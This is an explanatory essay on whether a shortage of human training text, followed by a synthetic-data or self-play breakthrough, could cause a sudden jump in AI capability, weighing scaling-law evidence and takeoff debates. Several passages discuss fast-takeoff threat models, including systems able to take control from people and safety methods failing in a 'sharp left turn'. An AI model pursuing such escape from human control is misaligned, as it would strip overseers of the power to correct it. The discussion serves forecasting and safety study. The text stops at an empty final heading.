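# A shortage of training text followed by a breakthrough in synthetic data or self-play

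## What the scenario says and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. The supply of that text grows slowly, while the computing power that companies use for training grows fast. In this scenario, an AI company has trained its models on nearly all the useful human text it can get. It keeps building data centres because customers still pay for its models, but a new model trained with ten times the computing power is only slightly better than the last. Two or three years later, the company's researchers find a way for models to produce training material that is as useful as human text. The company already has the chips, so it can use many of them for the new method at once, and within months its models improve as much as they otherwise would have in years.

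The scenario has four links:

1. Human text runs short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute that goes into the main stage of training quadruples every year.
2. Added compute then gains little.
3. A substitute for human text arrives late, when a large stock of chips has already built up.
4. The substitute absorbs the waiting chips quickly.

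The outcome depends on which of the scenario's assumptions fails. If a substitute for text comes into use before text runs short, no chips sit idle for lack of data and progress continues at its usual pace. If no substitute arrives, the stall lasts. If a substitute works but needs years of new engineering for each field, developers can put the chips to use only gradually, and capability also rises gradually.

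### How models learn and what it costs

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a whole word and often a piece of one. In large samples of English a token comes to about 0.8 words, by the estimate of Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*

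Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. It is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters that reads D tokens. For each parameter, predicting a token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more.

Most developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL needs tasks and scores but no text to imitate, so it is an obvious candidate for getting around a shortage of text.

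### Why a fixed amount of text sets a floor

The standard account of what compute buys comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving too low a probability to the token that came next, so lower is better. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the words so far rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small, and B/D^β is the loss added when it is trained on too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast each of these terms shrinks as the model or the text grows. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

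The practical lesson was that model size and the amount of training text should grow together, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Gopher, an older model, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens.

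If the amount of training text, D, stops growing, increasing the model size, N, still pushes A/N^α towards zero, but B/D^β stays constant. The loss therefore cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however many chips are used for training.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published plot, found that the first fitting procedure had stopped too early, and arrived at L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The table applies this formula first with all extra compute going into a larger model, and then with model and text growing equally. Both cases start from 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, and a model of 750 billion parameters, which gives the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

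| Training compute | Loss with text fixed at 15 trillion tokens | Loss with text growing alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.884 | 1.884 |
| 10 times | 1.865 | 1.862 |
| 100 times | 1.856 | 1.847 |
| 1,000 times | 1.852 | 1.837 |
| Without limit | 1.849 | 1.817 |

With a hundred times the compute and text to match, a developer gets below the lowest loss that any model could reach on the original 15 trillion tokens. The crossover comes at about seventy times the compute. This agrees with Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), who, in a web summary also titled *Will we run out of data?*, held text at an estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens and found that larger models could add the equivalent of up to a hundred times more compute before the gains levelled off. The tenfold increase matters just as much for the scenario, because there the loss is almost the same with fixed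 text (1.865) as with matching text (1.862). On this formula, a "data wall" would noticeably slow progress only after the first year or two.

The third decimal place is not very reliable. The experiments behind the formula stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, far short of the models in the table, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grows. The height of the floor is also sensitive to the fit. At 15 trillion tokens, the data term, which is the predicted loss due to limited text, is 0.032 with the corrected values and 0.072 with the original ones.

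The floor also depends on the training method. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula covers only text that a model reads once. Developers can also train a model on the same text repeatedly or change how they train it. Kim and colleagues tested this with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because the larger model fitted the quirks of its small training set. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, the loss fell steadily with model size towards a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. Researchers can therefore lower the floor without new text, in small steps as well as in one large one.

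### Idle chips and lost hours

"Idle compute" can mean chips that are switched off, or chips that run day and night on training that hardly improves the model. The scenario needs only the second kind, so busy data centres would not refute it. Chips count as idle in this sense if the company would gladly move them to a better use if one came along. Chips that serve paying customers are a harder case, because moving them costs revenue and a company would move only some.

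Forecasters call such a waiting stock an overhang, but they use the word in several ways. In *Hardware overhang*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, it means that enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists before anyone has written the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a case closer to this scenario, where new algorithms suddenly make far better use of existing machines. A forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, says the term has no agreed definition and suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition fits best here, because developers lack training material and would use the chips for training first. The discussion under the post adds that the relevant quantity is the hardware a laboratory could use if it wanted to, which may be far less than the world's supply.

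Nobody can save chip-hours for later. If 100,000 chips do nothing useful for three years, their owner still has 100,000 chips but can't recover the lost computation. Past computation remains useful only through what it produced, such as trained models, experimental results and stored output. Installed capacity can accumulate, but only if someone keeps buying chips.

If the capacity available for a single training run keeps quadrupling each year after text runs short, a laboratory could start a run 16 times as large as the last successful one after two years, and 64 times as large after three. If the company stops buying chips when the gains from larger runs fade, that capacity doesn't grow, and a breakthrough would have no extra capacity to draw on. The scenario therefore requires companies to keep investing while their largest training runs disappoint. Revenue from existing models could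 give them a reason to, but serving those customers would occupy many of the new chips. The size of any jump after a breakthrough depends heavily on how much companies keep investing and how many of the new chips remain available for training.

Plentiful hardware does not by itself produce a jump in AI progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if more hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using it, and that progress would jump only if the opportunity to use it appeared suddenly. AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that without a jump in something else. A text shortage that ends with a late discovery would be such a reason, provided the discovery is abrupt.

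### What could replace human text

There are three main candidates.

The most direct approach is to have one model write new documents or rephrase old ones, then train the next model on them. Models can produce enough text for this, since OpenAI's alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But Villalobos and colleagues warn that repeated training on model output can make later output more uniform and less realistic.

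In self-play, a model plays against itself or sets itself problems, and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero mastered board games this way, but a game has a winner, and the forum post *The Data Wall is Important* doubts that predicting text has any equivalent of winning.

Environments are simulated tasks with tools and a scoring rule, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. People or models have to build them. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including environments, according to a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

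Whichever of these methods succeeded, its value would depend on how many chips were available to run it. Researchers often describe a better method by its "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the factor of compute that the method saves. That factor can change with scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If a substitute for human text also saved more at larger scales, it would look modest in small trials and much better on a large stock of chips that a company already had. A substitute whose savings shrank with scale would disappoint when a company used all its chips on it.

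### How to measure suddenness

The significance of a fast rise depends on how quickly the measure was rising before, so the natural unit is years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than 10 years and calls them large at 100 years.

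Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a stall followed by a full catch-up counts as a discontinuity of zero, even if the catch-up takes a week. For example, a capability index might rise 15 points a year until text runs short, stand still for three years, and then gain 60 points in six months. That gain equals four years of progress at the old rate, but three and a half years have passed since the stall began, so the discontinuity is half a year. People would still see four years of progress arrive in six months, eight times the earlier pace. The half-year figure measures how far ahead of the old trend AI ended up, while the four years of progress in six months shows how little time people had to adjust.

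The choice of earlier rate can change the answer even more. If the index had risen by 3 points a year during the stall, and an analyst used that as the baseline, the same 60 points would equal 20 years of progress. The sensible baseline for this scenario is the rate before text ran short, because a slow enough stall can make any recovery look explosive.

Large jumps are rare by this measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten events in the history of technology that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some metric, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers looked specifically for abrupt cases, so the true frequency is lower than the list suggests. But a release could be worrying without reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Four years of AI progress in six months would leave companies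 and governments very little time to test the new systems or prepare for them.

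## The case for a sudden jump

People who expect sudden leaps in AI often point to human history. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that this comparison is misleading. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities could abruptly spread across many fields while the methods that keep it safe fail. Pope attributed the human leap to an oddity of evolution. A brain adjusts itself roughly a billion times as often as natural selection adjusts genes, but before culture, nearly everything an individual learned was lost when they died. Knowledge began to accumulate once people could pass it on. AI developers have no comparable source of learning left unused. Pope doubted that OpenAI had spent as much computation tuning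 the design of GPT-4, then its newest model, as it spent on the final training run.

Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, meaning a quick transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI systems might start doing AI research, or gather and refine their own training data. He expected either route to be less abrupt than the human leap. One reason was that he did not expect data refinement to coincide with a "massive resource overhang" like the one early humans drew on. A data wall could create such an overhang by leaving chips idle.

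### Learning without new text

In the comments under Pope's post, one reader proposed a third route to fast takeoff: autonomous learning, in which a system keeps getting better the longer it runs, without new material from outside. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself. Language models did not learn like this. More passes over the same text soon stopped helping, and the reader expected the self-training methods of the day to fail if anyone ran them indefinitely. The reader thought that a fast takeoff could start if someone one day made autonomous learning work stably in a language model.

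The proposer also doubted that such a takeoff would be as mild as Pope expected. AlphaZero was one of the first working systems of its type, and it passed the best human players after days of training. A stable method for language models would presumably help in every field at once.

A thought experiment suggests that the gain could be large. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good AI experiment. You can spend it reading AI papers in random order, at one second per word, without pausing or going back. Or you can read what looks promising, reread what confuses you and stop to think. Most people would learn far more the second way, and pretraining resembles the first. A model that could direct its own study might therefore learn more from each hour of computation than it did in pretraining, and the new method would then more than make up for the missing text.

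A more sceptical commenter accepted much of this, agreeing that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems switched overnight to learning as efficiently as people do while still taking in ten trillion tokens. A person reading one token a second would need about 317,000 years to read that much. The two disagreed about whether such a method would arrive in one step.

The most exact version of the case still comes from the sceptic, who set it out in order to doubt it. The sceptic introduced the shortage of text because developers will use human text as long as it is plentiful and autonomous learning is less efficient. In the sceptic's scenario, autonomous learning could cause a jump if text runs short and for years nobody can think of a technique to replace it. The first technique anyone finds then works very well, with no merely tolerable one before it. By then a large stock of computing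 power is available, so developers scale up a hundredfold in a short time, and the resulting systems are capable of taking control from people.

The case for a sudden jump depends on developers finding an excellent technique before a mediocre one. If a mediocre technique had come first, developers would have used their idle chips on it. Capability would have started rising earlier, and the excellent technique would have improved on a method already in use instead of ending the shortage of training text.

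The best-known statement of the shortage, which is only the start of the sequence, comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he predicted the end of pretraining in its familiar form because "we have but one internet". *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), by a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, quotes this alongside a remark that Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini project, made eleven months later. Vinyals, who was promoting his own product, reported that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0 was as big as any his team had seen, with "No walls in sight!" The two statements are compatible, because better methods can keep models improving while the supply of new text dwindles, in which case the shortage would not lead to years of stagnation.

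Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn as brains do, starts a longer argument with autonomous learning in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He treats it as separate from both scaling and AI systems doing AI research. Today's language models improve from one version to the next because people give them more layers, new data and new training methods, whereas no outsider gave early humans bigger brains or better lessons. But Byrnes bets that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

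### Why a method might arrive all at once

Research usually produces poor versions of a technique before good ones. Anyone arguing for a sudden jump has to explain why synthetic data or self-play would skip the poor versions, and the usual explanation is a threshold in the model's own judgement.

In an example from *The Data Wall is Important*, a model below the threshold wrongly predicts that people often say "fiddle dee dee" for no reason. It puts the phrase in the text it writes, and the next model, trained on that text, learns that the phrase is even more common. Every error the model fails to recognise can spread in the same way, so each round of self-training makes the model worse.

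A model that recognises its errors can discard the bad text and train on the rest, so each round starts from better material than the last. As another participant in the LessWrong thread put it, a model can teach itself in a field if it is better at judging its answers there than at producing them. Games and mathematics meet this condition because checking a win or a proof is easier than finding one. But the gains stop once the model's answers are as good as its judgement, unless its judgement has improved along the way.

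At an investment conference in May 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke of a "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is smart enough to write good training data. He said that things should be all right once models pass it, in a recording replayed in WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* He was claiming only that a shortage of text need not stop progress, although the term, which comes from black holes, suggests a dramatic crossing. His confidence is also not strong evidence. *The Data Wall is Important* points out that AI companies would sound confident with or without a solution, because investors and customers might leave a company that admitted doubt.

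The threshold could also be one of understanding. One commenter imagined giving copies of themselves at age 12 the whole internet and a thousand years to study it, and thought the copies would probably produce little of value. Copies at 19 might also fail, but they would have some chance of producing something extremely useful, because they could plan their studies and divide up the work. The commenter suspected that above some level, a learner stops absorbing whatever is around and starts choosing what to learn, and each gain then improves the next choice. An AI system that crossed that line would suddenly get far more out of text it had already read. If new text had run out, the old text would then be a second unused resource, alongside the chips. The commenter based this argument on introspection about growing up and cited no experiments on AI systems.

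### Whether a threshold produces a jump

A participant in the same thread, discussing the origins of human culture, compared such thresholds to epidemics, where a small change in the infection rate can make a large difference. A disease dies out if each patient infects slightly fewer than one other person on average, but spreads if the average rises slightly above one.

The comparison supports the case less well than it first appears to. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

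z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each patient infects at the start. At R = 0.99 there is no epidemic. At 1.01 about 2% of people fall ill, at 1.1 about 18%, and at 2 about 80%. Crossing the threshold decides whether an epidemic happens at all, but one that barely crosses it is small and slow.

Self-training would behave similarly if each round multiplied a model's skill by a fixed factor. If a round takes two weeks and raises skill by 1%, skill doubles in 70 rounds, or about 2.7 years. With a gain of 10% per round it doubles in about 15 weeks, and with 50% in less than four. So a model that has just passed the point where self-training begins to help instead of harm may still improve slowly for years.

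Defenders of the jump can answer that the gain per round would grow, because a better model is also a better judge. Suppose each round multiplies the model's margin above the threshold by 1.5, starting from a tenth of a point. The margin reaches one point after about six rounds and nearly 30 points after eight more. Users who saw only the finished models would notice almost no improvement for the first six rounds and then a steep climb. The researchers running the process could anticipate the climb, since they could measure the margin while it was still small. These figures are illustrative, and nobody in the thread offered measurements of how the gain per round changes as a model improves.

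A threshold also doesn't fit well with a stall. A model's judgement improves along with its other abilities, which are barely improving in this scenario. Its judgement would therefore reach the threshold slowly and pass it by only a small margin, and growth is slowest just past the threshold. To get well past it, the model would need something new, such as a much better way of checking its work. The late discovery of that technique would then explain the jump, and the threshold would explain only why earlier attempts had failed.

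Developers can also get some value from self-made text before a model is able to judge it alone. People can check samples, software tests can reject broken programs, and developers can mix in human documents to limit drift. One participant who replied to the argument about understanding thought the training data should cause no big discontinuity if developers used their existing models to filter or generate it. Each generation of models would already have done part of the work. A model may also be able to judge proofs long before it can judge business plans, in which case models would become able to judge their own text one field at a time.

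A threshold can explain why self-training fails for years and then starts to work, but it produces a sudden jump only if the gain per round quickly becomes large and the rounds are short. Idle chips help keep the rounds short because they let a developer generate and test more material in each one, but the rounds still have to run one after another.

### The facts the case depends on

The argument for a jump therefore depends on five claims about the world.

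1. Human text runs short in a way that developers can't get around by using it better. Ari Morcos, who runs the data company DatologyAI, told WBUR that better use of existing data could still bring hundredfold improvements. His company stands to gain if that is true, but even a fraction of it would postpone the shortage by years.
2. No half-good substitute comes into use during the stall.
3. Companies keep adding chips that they can turn over to the new method. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that much of what people call training may come to consist of running models to generate data. If so, the chips that serve customers would suit the work.
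4. The method works in many fields. Pope expected AI systems to reach a limit without fresh experiments, much as scientific theory gets only so far without new observations. In biology, say, a model might have to wait for the laboratory however many chips it had.
5. The method keeps its advantage when developers run it on a hundred times as much hardware.

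## The cases for gradual progress and for a long stall

The sceptical commenter who described how a sudden jump could happen saw no particular reason to expect developers to find an excellent method before a mediocre one, as the jump requires. A similar jump could happen without a shortage of text. Developers might keep scaling up an inefficient design such as the transformer for years without thinking of anything better, then discover a far more efficient one when they already have a large stock of chips to run it on. In both versions, the jump comes from one sudden, large improvement in algorithms. The commenter thought the evidence made such improvements unlikely in AI generally, and no more likely in autonomous learning.

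### Mediocre methods already exist

Crude ways for a model to learn without new human text already existed when the commenter wrote. A developer could have a model try to prove theorems and train it on the proofs that a proof checker accepts. The commenter expected such a model to improve at some kinds of mathematics with no clear limit, but much more slowly than mathematicians do, and probably more slowly than it would from good human text. Few researchers had publicly put much work into such methods, because human text was easier to get and selecting it carefully probably gave better results. Researchers might therefore have lacked a good substitute because they had not tried hard to find one, and a real shortage would soon change that.

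The commenter guessed that learning without human text might take about 5 times as much compute for the same result, and probably less than 100 times as much, but was very unsure of the upper figure. If a company's training compute quadruples every year, it grows fivefold in about 14 months and a hundredfold in about 3.3 years. Progress would pause for that long and then resume at its earlier pace, provided the multiple stays the same at larger scales.

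A growing stock of chips also makes less efficient methods worth using. While text is plentiful, nobody wants a method that needs 50 times as much compute as pretraining on human text. After three years of shortage, a company with 64 times its earlier capacity could use that method to surpass its last successful model, and it would have few other uses for the chips. The longer the shortage lasts, the less efficient a method can be and still end it. A large overhang can build up only if every available method fails, however much compute a company uses. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they had no good use for the extra ones.

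Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make than the invention itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first. Christiano applied the same argument to investment. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train one that would transform the world but not take it over.

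Progress described as "gradual" can still be fast. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this essay in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a sudden takeoff, accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors have a proportional effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes could not fly even 80% more slowly. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. His main example was chimpanzees,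 which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way people are. AI developers select for usefulness all the time. If some general ability makes a system far more useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even if that makes the system slower or more expensive. Christiano also thought that developers could already have built systems that learn without limit on their own, but had not bothered because such systems would be very slow. The commenter thought something similar about theorem proving.

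For training data, Christiano's argument seems stronger. A training method that achieves half the hoped-for gain still gives a company a better model to sell, unlike an aeroplane that almost flies, which can't carry passengers. Yudkowsky's objection applies if self-training makes models worse until it passes a threshold, because the early versions then have no commercial value. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

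### How old text and new money could prevent a stall

Progress might also continue because text will run out later than it seems. In a LessWrong discussion of the data wall, one participant argued that there was already enough public text for training runs costing $100 billion, since developers can use it more than once. Under the usual scaling law, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If four passes over the data are worth about as much as four times the text, as the participant believed, a company can use 16 times the compute before it needs new text, which is two years of compute growth at the recent rate. The participant expected companies to run out of money before they ran out of data.

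Another forum commenter described AI companies as running a huge pipeline in which they identify valuable skills their models lack, build or buy training material for those skills, and include it in the next big training run. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this kind of activity to argue that good environments for reinforcement learning would not produce the leap some people expected. It argued that companies had been acquiring better environments all along, that these had probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements would keep the trend going without pushing progress above it.

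Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is confident that companies can buy their way past a shortage. "The market economy will find a way," he said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Within two years, AI companies' spending on outside data had risen to billions of dollars a year. They also produce data on their own chips, using perhaps 20% of their compute by some guesses.

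Davidson thinks AI systems could automate AI research, generate training material for their successors and soon find a learning method as efficient as the human one, so he does not expect slow progress overall. We know such a method is possible because people learn this efficiently. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. In his account, automated research would cause a fast rise without an earlier stall or a stock of idle chips. His view therefore contradicts the scenario's first half more than its second.

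Even a very capable AI researcher would have to wait for experiments. A participant in the autonomous-learning thread imagined an AI system that plans an experiment in an hour and succeeds 75% of the time, and a person who needs a week and succeeds 50% of the time. If the experiment is a three-week training run, the person gets a result after 28 days and the system after 21, so the system has only twice as many successes per day. The proposer of autonomous learning replied that the comparison treats the system's ability as fixed, whereas someone who spends a week on a problem becomes permanently smarter. That reply is fair if the system learns from each project, but the system would still get experimental results only every three weeks.

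### Why progress could stall for decades

A substitute may not be ready when text runs short. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time as the money for larger training runs. Unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first, companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present pace beyond about 2029. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining, it will not fill the gap, and the wait could last decades. A comment on the essay adds that human learning shows far greater efficiency is possible, but there is no guarantee that anyone will discover how to reproduce it by 2027 or 2035.

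Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested a lag of perhaps two or three years between slower growth in compute and slower progress in AI. A funding slowdown in 2029 might therefore not affect models noticeably until 2031 or 2032. The slowdown would also leave fewer idle chips available to exploit a later breakthrough.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that money can quickly buy what models need to learn. AI research involves designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, running huge computing clusters and making the chips for them. Much of the knowledge this requires exists only in the heads of people who do the work, and some depends on studies nobody has carried out, so better learning methods do not help where the data doesn't exist.

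Reed gave Transformer the example of every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering questions whenever an AI system got stuck. He expected the project to need months of recordings before training could begin. He also expected the first attempt to fail, and researchers to need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. He suspected that automated researchers would be especially weak at inventing new approaches to AI, the kind of work that could end the shortage.

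Models can't easily write this missing material themselves, because they need data from a messy workplace to understand it well enough to simulate it accurately. Transformer describes a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that illustrates the problem. Developers improved the cars through repeated trials, much as AlphaZero improved at chess, but the process took decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints limited how fast each round of learning could go.

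### Why reinforcement learning still needs experts

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, since the model learns from its own successful attempts, which works only if it sometimes succeeds.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a task, a thousand attempts give it about a 63% chance of at least one success. If its chance is 1 in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a 1 in a million chance of completing a 20-step job. A company with a thousand times as many chips could still find a success, but ten more steps would multiply the computing power needed by about a thousand again.

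Developers therefore pay people to show the model how to do the job, which raises its chance of success to a useful level. Patel thinks this takes "mind-stretching amounts" of expert work in every field. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write grading rules and explain their reasoning. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts.

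The difference in reading is larger still. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

Bigger models would not close this gap. Patel applied the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. Under the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large model would need about 1.9 trillion tokens to match a model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about an eighth as much text. Human learners seem to follow a different curve, which developers cannot reach by using more chips with the present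 method.

### Whether evolution supplied the missing data

One explanation for why people can learn from so little text is that evolution did most of the learning in advance. A child's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so the child's reading is only a small, final part of the data behind its intelligence. A model starts from random numbers and has to learn everything from its training text. If this explanation is right, human efficiency gives little reason to expect a quick way around the shortage, because researchers would have to replace an immense amount of past experience.

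Patel objects that evolutionary experience could not fit into our genes. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, with only 1 to 2% of it coding for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution could have passed on good settings and goals for learning, but not the knowledge. It also doesn't explain why models need so much help even after pretraining, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

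The senses do not seem to account for the difference either. Patel estimates that including sights and sounds would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that training models on images as well as text is useful but has not much changed the rate at which they improve with scale.

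The genome is small, but a short recipe can still take enormous effort to find. Evolution tested its recipes on countless animals over an immense period, and researchers might need a comparably large search. However, evolution searched very wastefully. An animal with a slightly better brain might die in an accident and leave no offspring, whereas researchers can measure a 1% improvement and build on it. Evolution also may not have selected very strongly for intelligence.

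If human efficiency depends on a vast store of inherited experience, the shortage could last a long time. If it depends on a compact learning recipe, a single team could discover that recipe, which might improve learning in every field at once. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel called himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term.

### How the two sides answer each other

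People who expect gradual progress can accept most of Reed's and Patel's evidence. Reed spoke of a takeoff that took several years longer, and during those years companies would keep collecting data and improving their models. Self-driving cars took decades but improved along the way. If each skill needs hundreds of experts, an AI company can hire them for one skill after another, and its progress would be gradual.

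Patel also explains why inefficient learning may not matter commercially. A company can afford to train a model on all the public code on GitHub, far more than a person needs to read to become a competent programmer, because it trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Common office tasks are therefore worth teaching even at great expense. This would give companies revenue and a reason to keep buying chips while their models still learned inefficiently.

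People who expect a stall can reply that Christiano's argument is only about the order in which methods arrive. A poor method may well come before a good one, but both could be decades away. Steady progress so far has relied on text that people had already written for other purposes, and companies can't buy the results of studies that nobody has done. A model that improves endlessly at proving theorems may learn little about running a company. Davidson disagrees on this last point. He thinks a system able to learn law, drug discovery and computer games quickly would have mastered learning itself, and would need only a small sample of real-world tasks to confirm it.

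The commenter's penalty estimate shows how close the two positions can be. A shortage with a fivefold penalty would delay progress by about a year, but companies would need nearly seven years of fourfold annual growth to make up for a 10,000-fold penalty, and they might stop investing long before then.

The three views differ on these questions of fact:

| Question | Sudden jump | Gradual progress | Long stall |
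|---|---|---|---|
| How much more can developers get from existing human text? | Too little to bridge the wait for a new method | Enough for several more years | Too little to bridge a wait of decades |
| Do weak substitutes for human text already work? | No, they fail until someone finds a very good one | Yes, at perhaps 5 to 100 times the compute | Only where answers are easy to check |
| Does skill in checkable fields carry over to others? | Yes, to most fields at once | Partly, and companies can pay to fill the gaps | Very little |
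| How much expert help does each new skill need? | Very little once the new method arrives | A great deal, but companies can afford it | More than companies can buy, because some of the knowledge doesn't exist yet |
| Do companies keep adding chips when larger training runs disappoint? | Yes, for years | They rarely face the choice, because some method always pays | No, growth slows around the end of the decade |

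## How much human text is left and how far it can be stretched

Nobody has counted the world's text, so any predicted date for a shortage depends on an estimate. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index, the web pages its search engine can find, contains about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free web archive that supplies most open training sets. A token takes up about 4 bytes. These central figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each gave a median of 510 trillion.

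Most of that text adds little to a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, a model did best when trained on a carefully chosen 10% of the archive, and the rest seemed no more useful than repeating that 10%. They concluded that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the good text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated is as useful as having two to five times as much text. If 20% of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens provide about 100 trillion distinct tokens, equivalent to about 300 trillion in training. This matches the published estimate of 300 trillion, which has a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About two-thirds of that estimate therefore comes from repetition.

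In early 2024, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection from the growth of computing power and projected that the stock would be fully used by 2028 (median), with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Training on the full stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times their figure for GPT-4.

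Training sets are growing so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock of text would only slightly change when developers run out. If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens rather than the estimated 300 trillion, they would run out about 16 months later. If they can use only half of the 300 trillion, they would run out about nine months earlier.

### Why the first forecast came too early

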